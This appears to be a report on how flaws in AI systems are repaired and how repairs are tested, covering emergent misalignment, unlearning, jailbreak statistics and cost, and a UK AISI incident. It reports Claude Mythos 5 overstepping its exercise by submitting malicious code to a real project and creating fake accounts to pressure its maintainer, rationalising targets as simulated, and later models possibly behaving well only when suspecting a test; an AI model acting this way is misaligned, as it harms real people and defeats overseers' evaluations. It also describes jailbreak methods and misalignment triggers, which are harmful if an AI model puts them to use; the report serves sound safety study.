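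Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, with advice from internal and external experts. It then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The new version, announced on 7 August, reduced biology-related fallbacks from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. It allows many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug development.

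The number of fallbacks isn't enough to judge the change, since switching the filter off would eliminate them. Suppose 1,000 biology questions include 100 that the filter should block. The old filter blocks all 1,000 and the new one blocks 150. If those 150 include all 100 risky questions, the new filter blocks only 50 harmless ones, down from 900. But the 150 could also be 80 risky questions and 70 harmless ones, which would let 20 risky questions through. Anthropic didn't publish the share of risky requests that each version catches, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety, or by how much. Still, Anthropic published even less about the false positives of its new cybersecurity classifier than this 85% figure.

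### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

A developer that wants to change the model itself usually fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. The training program calculates how likely the model is to write the desired answer, adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely, and repeats this for thousands of examples. The shop's examples would be conversations that give the right return period. A small run may take only hours, though testing the result takes longer. Unlike a filter, the change is stored in the weights, so every copy of the fine-tuned model includes it. But the model uses the same weights for every subject, so training on one can change its behaviour on others.

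In an extreme example from 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each training set had 6,000 examples. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers did not become malicious. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for developers to find in training data.

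OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that only 30 training steps on secure code, or 120 examples, brought a model misaligned by training on insecure code down to 0% misaligned answers. (The accompanying paper gives 35 steps and 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer.) Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have reduced the general misalignment more than the insecure coding that led to it. A developer that knows which subject the misalignment came from should therefore take the repair data from that subject.

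### Diagnosis from a model's internals

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations of a middle layer into 2.1 million simpler patterns, or features, many of which a person can interpret. They compared the activations before and after the bad training, picked the 1,000 features that had increased most, and tested each one by adding it to the activations while the model wrote.

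The most influential feature normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The suppression was almost complete in the model trained on insecure code but weaker in the one trained on bad legal advice. This is strong evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

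The feature could also provide an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Other experiments support the general idea:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models, and could return misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour by adjusting single features.
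- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a persona-related pattern throughout the bad training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. The pattern was already in the model before that training.
- OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, found that bad training also weakens a feature linked to ChatGPT's usual manner. Strengthening that feature again brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested, without making the answers incoherent.

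This evidence supports a fairly narrow kind of diagnosis. Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared a model before and after a short round of training on one subject. They acknowledge that real training is longer and broader. Before releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI would have had to work out which of millions of features to watch. It may be possible to narrow that search. When the researchers used only the training examples, without the misalignment questions, they still found the toxic persona among the 100 features that rose most. An engineer could read through 100 features before a release, but would still need to find out which of them affect behaviour and how.

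Asking a model about itself is a poor substitute for testing its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned an open model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

### Good training can hide a flaw

OpenAI's repaired model passed the test that had originally exposed it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) changed the test. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, compared with OpenAI's 120. On the standard questions, the model seemed almost perfectly well behaved. When they added a system prompt asking for each answer to be formatted as code, misaligned answers became about ten times as common, at 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave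 none. That is only about ten answers, from eight questions with 100 answers each across three training runs. The extra training had therefore removed most of the problem but not all of it, and little of what remained had shown up on the standard questions.

Mixing good data with the bad hid much more of the misalignment. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions with the code-like prompt. In another experiment, the researchers trained it on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model's answers were harmless when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

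A developer that knows what the bad data looked like can test with similar prompts, but if bad examples entered a huge training set by accident, nobody knows which cue to try. The repair may not last either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that a misaligned model can recover within 40 good examples, but finds that, when the training sets are properly matched, further bad data can misalign the repaired model again.

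### Unlearning

Some flaws are knowledge that a model should not have, such as the personal contact details that researchers extracted from ChatGPT in 2023. Unlearning is meant to remove such knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only to methods that make a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data. They object that researchers also use the term for training a model to refuse or avoid a subject, which can leave the knowledge in place.

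Retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive, so most methods adjust the finished model. A common approach is to minimise

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material, called the forget set. The second term rises if the model gets worse at the material it should keep, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested methods of this kind on Yi-6B, a small open model. At its gentlest setting, one method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 71.0%, and on the material to keep from 65.5% to 58.5%. Briefly retraining the model on the forget set brought its accuracy there back to about 77%. Stronger settings did more damage, and lasting removal without wider harm was very rare. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025)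 describes the same choice between forgetting that others can reverse and forgetting that ruins the model's other abilities.

A model retrained on the forget set may recover a capability simply because it is taught the material again. To control for this, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, included a model that had never learnt the material. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost exactly matched, even on Korean text. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learnt it much faster, so something useful must have survived in its weights.

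A new model with random weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learnt Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues developed this into a repair method. They first suppress the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning, then damage the weights with random noise:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

Here θ stands for the weights, N is the noise and β sets its scale. If α is 0, nothing changes, while a value of 1 erases the old weights. The last step trains the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. More damage makes the removal more durable but requires more retraining. At the strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computing power. That is still an enormous amount of computing for a leading model, and the models in the language experiment had only 100 million parameters.

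It seems easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to remove it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text on potentially dangerous biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, while safeguards added after training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a developer can filter data only for its next model, which doesn't help people using the current one.

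The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had found it. Unlearning has a similar gap. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that testing a model alone can't establish that information is gone from a system with external memory, or that it is still gone after later updates. A customer gains very little if the shop's chatbot forgets their address but can still look it up in old conversations.

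### Hosted models and downloaded copies

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users in about a day because the model ran on servers it controlled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly and which had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall or centrally monitor the existing copies, or make anyone replace them. Users can also easily switch off any filter that comes with the model. Changes to the weights are harder to remove, but enough further training can undo them too.

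Even a fix to a hosted system may not reach everyone. For example, apps that use GPT-4o through the API could keep its old behaviour after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

Customised versions make repairs harder still. Many organisations download a model that somebody else has fine-tuned for a particular task, often without knowing exactly how. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, with its standard safety-trained version. Their safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average, but one scored 14.2 points lower and another 6.2 points higher. The eight include the raw model from before safety training, and without it the average drop is about 3.1 points.

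Han and Takahashi then made a small patch from the safety-trained model's internal activations. An operator can load it onto any version from the same family without retraining, and can later remove it. The patch raised the Llama group's safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than they had lost, with little effect on general ability or on refusals of harmless requests. In a second family, Qwen, safety hadn't fallen on average, but the patch still raised it, with a sharper trade-off against usefulness. The researchers don't claim that the patch would withstand attackers who adapt to it or have access to the weights.

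Such a patch makes a repair easy, but every operator still has to hear about the flaw, recognise that their model belongs to the affected family, and test the patch on their own version. Conventional software has the same problem, though its customers more often run identical copies. The problem is becoming more serious because open models are now quite close to the best closed ones. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap at less than a year and described the techniques for reducing open models' risks as immature.

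One advantage of downloaded weights for repairs is that researchers can keep the faulty version of a model and run it beside the corrected one. They couldn't do this with Copilot after Microsoft patched it.

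## What shows that a flaw has been fixed

A tester who can run the faulty and corrected versions of a model side by side must still decide what result would count as a repair. Developers, regulators and security researchers use different criteria, so a fix can meet one and fail another. Even when they agree on a criterion, passing a test is often weaker evidence than it seems, especially if an attacker is looking for a way around the fix or the model detects signs that it is being tested.

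### Six criteria

People who judge fixes use at least six criteria:

- The reported case no longer reproduces. Software companies commonly close bug reports on this basis, and Anthropic's main evidence for its repair of Fable 5 was that the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.
- Variants of the reported case fail too. UK AISI applied this criterion to OpenAI's biological safeguards, which its testers attacked again after each repair.
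- The root cause is gone. Anthropic's engineers looked for causes when they repaired Claude's server bugs, and NIST offers root cause analysis as an addition to SI-2, its control on flaw remediation.
- The remaining risk is below an agreed level. A severity scale for jailbreaks makes this possible, provided that somebody decides which ratings are tolerable.
- Harm in use has fallen. OpenAI relied on this when it estimated that bad answers to people in distress had dropped by 65 to 80%, and Waymo when it pointed out that it had received no citations since March 2026.
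- No new fault has appeared. SI-2 requires organisations to test updates for side effects, and a programmer whose harmless requests keep hitting a new filter may care about little else.

The table applies five of these criteria to fixes from the cases. It leaves out the agreed level of risk because no developer or regulator seems to have published one for any of these flaws.

| Fix | Reported case | Variants | Root cause | Harm in use | New faults |
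| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o rollback | Gone | Restored version also flattered users | Not corrected | No figures | None reported |
| Exact sampling method for Claude | Gone | No known repeat | Corrected | No figures | None reported |
| EchoLeak patch | Gone | Three similar flaws in 2026 | Not corrected | None known before or after | None reported |
| Fable 5 classifier | Over 99% blocked | No figures | Hacking ability remains | No figures | More false positives |
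| Waymo update | Gone, on Waymo's narrow definition | Passes with other causes | One cause corrected | No citations since March 2026 | None reported |

The verdicts on EchoLeak differ the most. An engineer who considers only the reported attack would close the report, but Cato's researchers, who consider the underlying weakness, could reasonably say that Copilot still has that weakness.

Correcting one cause of a flaw doesn't always improve the product. When Anthropic corrected one cause of its sampling problems and removed the old workaround, some of Claude's answers got worse. An engineer who checked only that cause would have concluded that the fix worked.

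Harm in use probably matters most to the public, but it can decrease for reasons unrelated to the fix. Relocating bus stops in Austin may have improved Waymo's record, and GPT-4o's flattery reached fewer people as users moved to newer models.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a flaw appears with probability *p* each time someone tests for it, and the tests are independent of one another. The chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about

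*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If 300 tests produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Showing that an error is now very rare takes a very large test. To show that its chatbot now gives the wrong return period in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, the online shop needs about 300,000 conversations without that error. That is too many for a human tester to check, but a program can check each conversation for the correct period. The shop has 100,000 conversations about returns every day, so three days without an error would be enough.

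Waymo could make a similar calculation. It says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If there were 2,000 encounters a week, and cameras would have caught every illegal pass, 20 school weeks without a citation would put the rate of illegal passes below 3 in 40,000 encounters, or about one in 13,000. The real limit is higher, because cameras miss some passes and many encounters may not involve a stopped bus.

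A low failure rate is much less reassuring when the person causing the failure can try again. If each independent attempt at a jailbreak has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In 300 attempts it is 95%, yet a tester who sees 300 clean results can barely rule out that 1% rate. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers need about 5,800 clean results, or 58 for each attempt the attacker can make.

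Limiting the number of attempts can therefore be as useful as lowering the success rate. If a company bans an account after ten attempts, the same attacker's chance falls from 63% to just under 10%, unless they open another account.

### Tests that repeat one another

All of these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent, which is less common than it looks. Suppose the 300 tests are 30 questions, each worded ten ways. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the tester has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit on the failure rate is about 10%, not 1%.

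In practice the wordings will agree only partly. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 55, and the limit is 5.5%. Developers often report how many prompts they tested, but a reader who doesn't know how similar the prompts were can't tell how much the number means.

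Test results can depend on each other even when the prompts are worded differently, as they did because of sticky routing during Claude's routing bug. A team that builds all its attacks with the same software will tend to keep missing the same weaknesses. If the developer has trained the model on the reported attack and obvious rewordings of it, a test using similar prompts measures how well the model learnt those examples.

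Using a test that somebody else designed reduces the risk that a developer has tuned its model to pass. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's released models, an exercise OpenAI described as the first of its kind. Neither company could have tuned its model to the other's private tests, though both may have overlooked the same problems.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

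The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet later. That is reasonable for a car's encounters with school buses, but not for attacks, because an attacker looks for weaknesses and uses each refusal as a clue to what might work next.

Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a filter. A random test of 300 prompts has only a 0.03% chance of including such a prompt. But a person who finds one can reuse it, and their success rate may then be close to 100%, which makes the rate among random prompts almost irrelevant.

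Published tests suggest how large the difference can be. *aiXamine* (2026), a system for evaluating models' safety, security and privacy, scored models against a collection of known jailbreaks and against PAIR, an attack in which another AI model revises its prompt after each failure. A higher score means the model resisted more attacks.

| Model | Known jailbreaks | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
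| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 |

In the first column alone, Claude, GPT-5 and Grok look about equally safe. The last row shows that a model can do well on both tests, but PAIR is only one adaptive attack, and a human expert might find attacks that PAIR misses.

The time needed to jailbreak a model is another useful measure of whether a fix has helped. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at UK AISI, reports that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. Testers still broke every system they tried, so a criterion that no variant should work would not capture this improvement.

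### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev of NIST argues that no amount of such work can ever make a system completely secure. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel proved that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats guardrails as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it, and uses a later version of Gödel's argument by Gregory Chaitin. The proof has five steps:

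1. Take all the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because anyone can turn a forbidden prompt into a longer one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
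3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for at least one of them. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This search program is short. It consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is much shorter than *n*.
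5. The program would then output a prompt that, according to the proof the checker has just accepted, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for a finite set of prompts. The set is still far too large to test, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

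Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompt will evade it. This last step is weaker than the others. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and the paper doesn't show that a guardrail must verify it before blocking the prompt. A chatbot that refused every request would be useless, but it would be following a finite rule and nobody could jailbreak it.

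The conclusion is still very plausible for a system that answers useful questions. Vassilev points out that a request to show how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and that language offers endless ways to hide intent. The record Davies describes, in which every system was eventually broken, also supports him.

Even if every step of the proof holds, the theorem establishes only that a bypass exists, not how many attempts or how much money an attacker would need to find it, or how harmful the answer would be. It would apply equally to a system that fails in ten minutes and to one whose only remaining bypass takes a century to find and yields information available in any library. Vassilev makes part of this point, noting that the proof doesn't provide a method for finding bypasses and that defenders can still make them harder to find.

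In June 2026 NIST used the proof to argue against "one and done" security. Vassilev recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against whatever the teams find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a working prompt cost more than attackers can afford, which is a form of the agreed-level criterion with the level measured in dollars.

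### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI tried to measure that cost in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of four leading models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and about cyberattacks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

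| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The gap between the models is the most useful result, and it is far too large to be sampling error. Vassilev's theorem applies equally to all four models, yet an attacker would have to spend at least 50 times as much on the last two as on Gemini. But an attacker can choose the weakest model, so one company's fix may do little for the public unless its competitors make the same fix.

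The results also show how much random testing can understate the danger. Only 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, but 77% of the expert-guided ones were. For Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good but limited evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 1,000 random tests means fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks. If the 1,000 were a fair sample of 100 million, up to 300,000 could still work. The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, so the true cost could be much higher, or the search might never succeed. Timm and colleagues also didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's answers, or assess how useful the answers would have been to a real attacker.

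FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after it returned with its new classifier, so the result is also evidence about that repair. It suggests that common attacks don't make the model help with whole areas of forbidden requests. However, the bypass that led to the model's suspension was narrow, and this test doesn't count a method as universal if it works on only a few specific tasks. Fable 5 could therefore score zero even if several such bypasses still worked.

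Timm and colleagues also propose a minimum standard, under which known or easily discovered versions of these jailbreaks should not reliably produce dangerous help. They stress that meeting it doesn't make a model secure, but failing it shows that the developer hasn't used defences its competitors already use. This gives developers and governments a definite standard to debate. The standard also has to cover several domains at once. For example, Grok 4.5 eliminated all ten universal biology jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but had about as many as before, or more, in each of the other four domains.

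### What Claude Mythos 5 did in a test

Attackers can make a fix look better in testing than it is in use, and so can the model itself. The best-documented example is Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model that shares its weights with Fable 5.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, according to Shivam in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* explains that the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber classifiers. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)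 reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of about 21%.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted.

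During the exercise, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have believed they were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restarting the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They simulated everything the model did afterwards, so nothing reached the internet.

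After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic also ran separate replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

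If UK AISI had simply asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer was acceptable, it would often have passed.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing its task. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They acknowledge that their evidence for the underlying cause is indirect, since they didn't have the details of the model's training.

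### Lower rates and more suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone unrelated to its task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it didn't, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
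| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models misbehaved far less often than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment. A model that recognises an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended, may behave well for that reason alone. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility that it was in such a test in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often.

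A simple calculation shows how much suspicion could explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks at a rate *a*. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, the measured rate is

(1 − *s*) × *a*

For Mythos 5, *s* is 2% and the measured rate is 60%, so *a* is about 61%. A later model with the same tendency would score 1% if it suspected a test in about 98% of runs. If a later model suspected a test in 80% of runs, a score of 1% would mean that it attacked in 5% of the remaining runs. That would be a large improvement on 61%, but still five times the published score.

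The calculation assumes that models always write down their suspicions, but they may not. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test in 45% of cases, although the question itself may have prompted the idea.

Suspicion can also raise a model's attack rate, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 said this in fewer than 10% of its runs. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less impressive than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles and might attack an easier target.

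### Separating a repair from good behaviour in tests

The first step is to report results separately for runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but there may be too few of them. If only 10 of 300 runs were free of suspicion and none of the 300 included an attack, the true attack rate in runs without suspicion could still be as high as 26%, because the other 290 runs provide almost no evidence about that rate.

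Testers can also vary how realistic the scenarios are. If the attack rate rises as suspicion falls, the original score overstated the repair. If it stays near zero throughout, the repair is probably genuine. This only works if the realistic version fools the model, which is getting harder to achieve. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it so often recognised the simulation. Researchers with access to a model's weights could try to suppress the internal patterns linked to suspicion, much as OpenAI's researchers suppressed the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, and then repeat the test. A rise in attacks would be strong evidence that suspicion had been preventing some attacks, provided the change hadn't damaged the model in other ways.

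Reviewing records of ordinary work doesn't require a convincing simulation. After four earlier incidents in other cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. But an automated reviewer can accept a model's invalid reasoning as justification for its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason. A reviewer that sees the actions but not the reasoning might do better in such cases.

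Knowing how Anthropic trained its later models would also help. The low rates are easier to believe if it taught them to check whether a target is real than if it trained them on scenarios that look like UK AISI's test. Outsiders usually can't tell which a developer did.

A test that finds no instances of a flaw should be interpreted carefully. UK AISI found no instances of three earlier Claude models sabotaging research, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal such a model.

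UK AISI repaired its test environment before it had an answer about the model. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the evaluations. It could resume most of its testing by 1 October. These measures don't change the model's tendency to attack, but they are easier to verify than a fix to the model, because a network control works the same way whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

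### Whether to close a flaw

The main argument for closing a flaw at a stated level of risk is accountability. A developer that never declares anything fixed has no standard to meet. If it commits to a numerical limit, outsiders can check whether it meets that limit and regulators can hold it to it. For example, Anthropic might have said in June 2026 that testers who knew the original bypass and had 40 hours each should find no variant that works more than 1% of the time, and that the new filter should block no more than 0.5% of harmless requests. The government could have accepted those limits or asked for stricter ones, and everyone would have known what Fable 5 had to do to return. A stated limit also lets engineers move on to a worse flaw instead of spending their limited time on the last traces of this one.

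People who think a flaw should never be marked as closed can reply that any such number goes out of date, because it describes one version of a system and the attackers of one month. If someone spends $14,200 to find a jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it for free. New versions can also bring old problems back, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave more bad replies in simulated conversations about self-harm than the model before it. Once a company marks a flaw as closed, it may also move the people watching for it to other work.

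The second argument holds for weaknesses that attackers can search for and for tendencies that come from a model's weights, because in those cases nobody can list all the ways the system might fail. It is much less convincing for a flaw like Claude's routing bug. An automatic test can catch a repeat, so keeping that flaw open would achieve very little.

For the harder flaws, a developer can close the individual report at a stated level and say in advance what would reopen it, such as a new model version, a new tool, an easier attack or a real incident. Somebody then has to keep checking for these, which is expensive, as NIST acknowledges. The online shop can't employ a red team to attack its chatbot every week, so it depends on the developer to do that testing and to tell it when a fix stops working.
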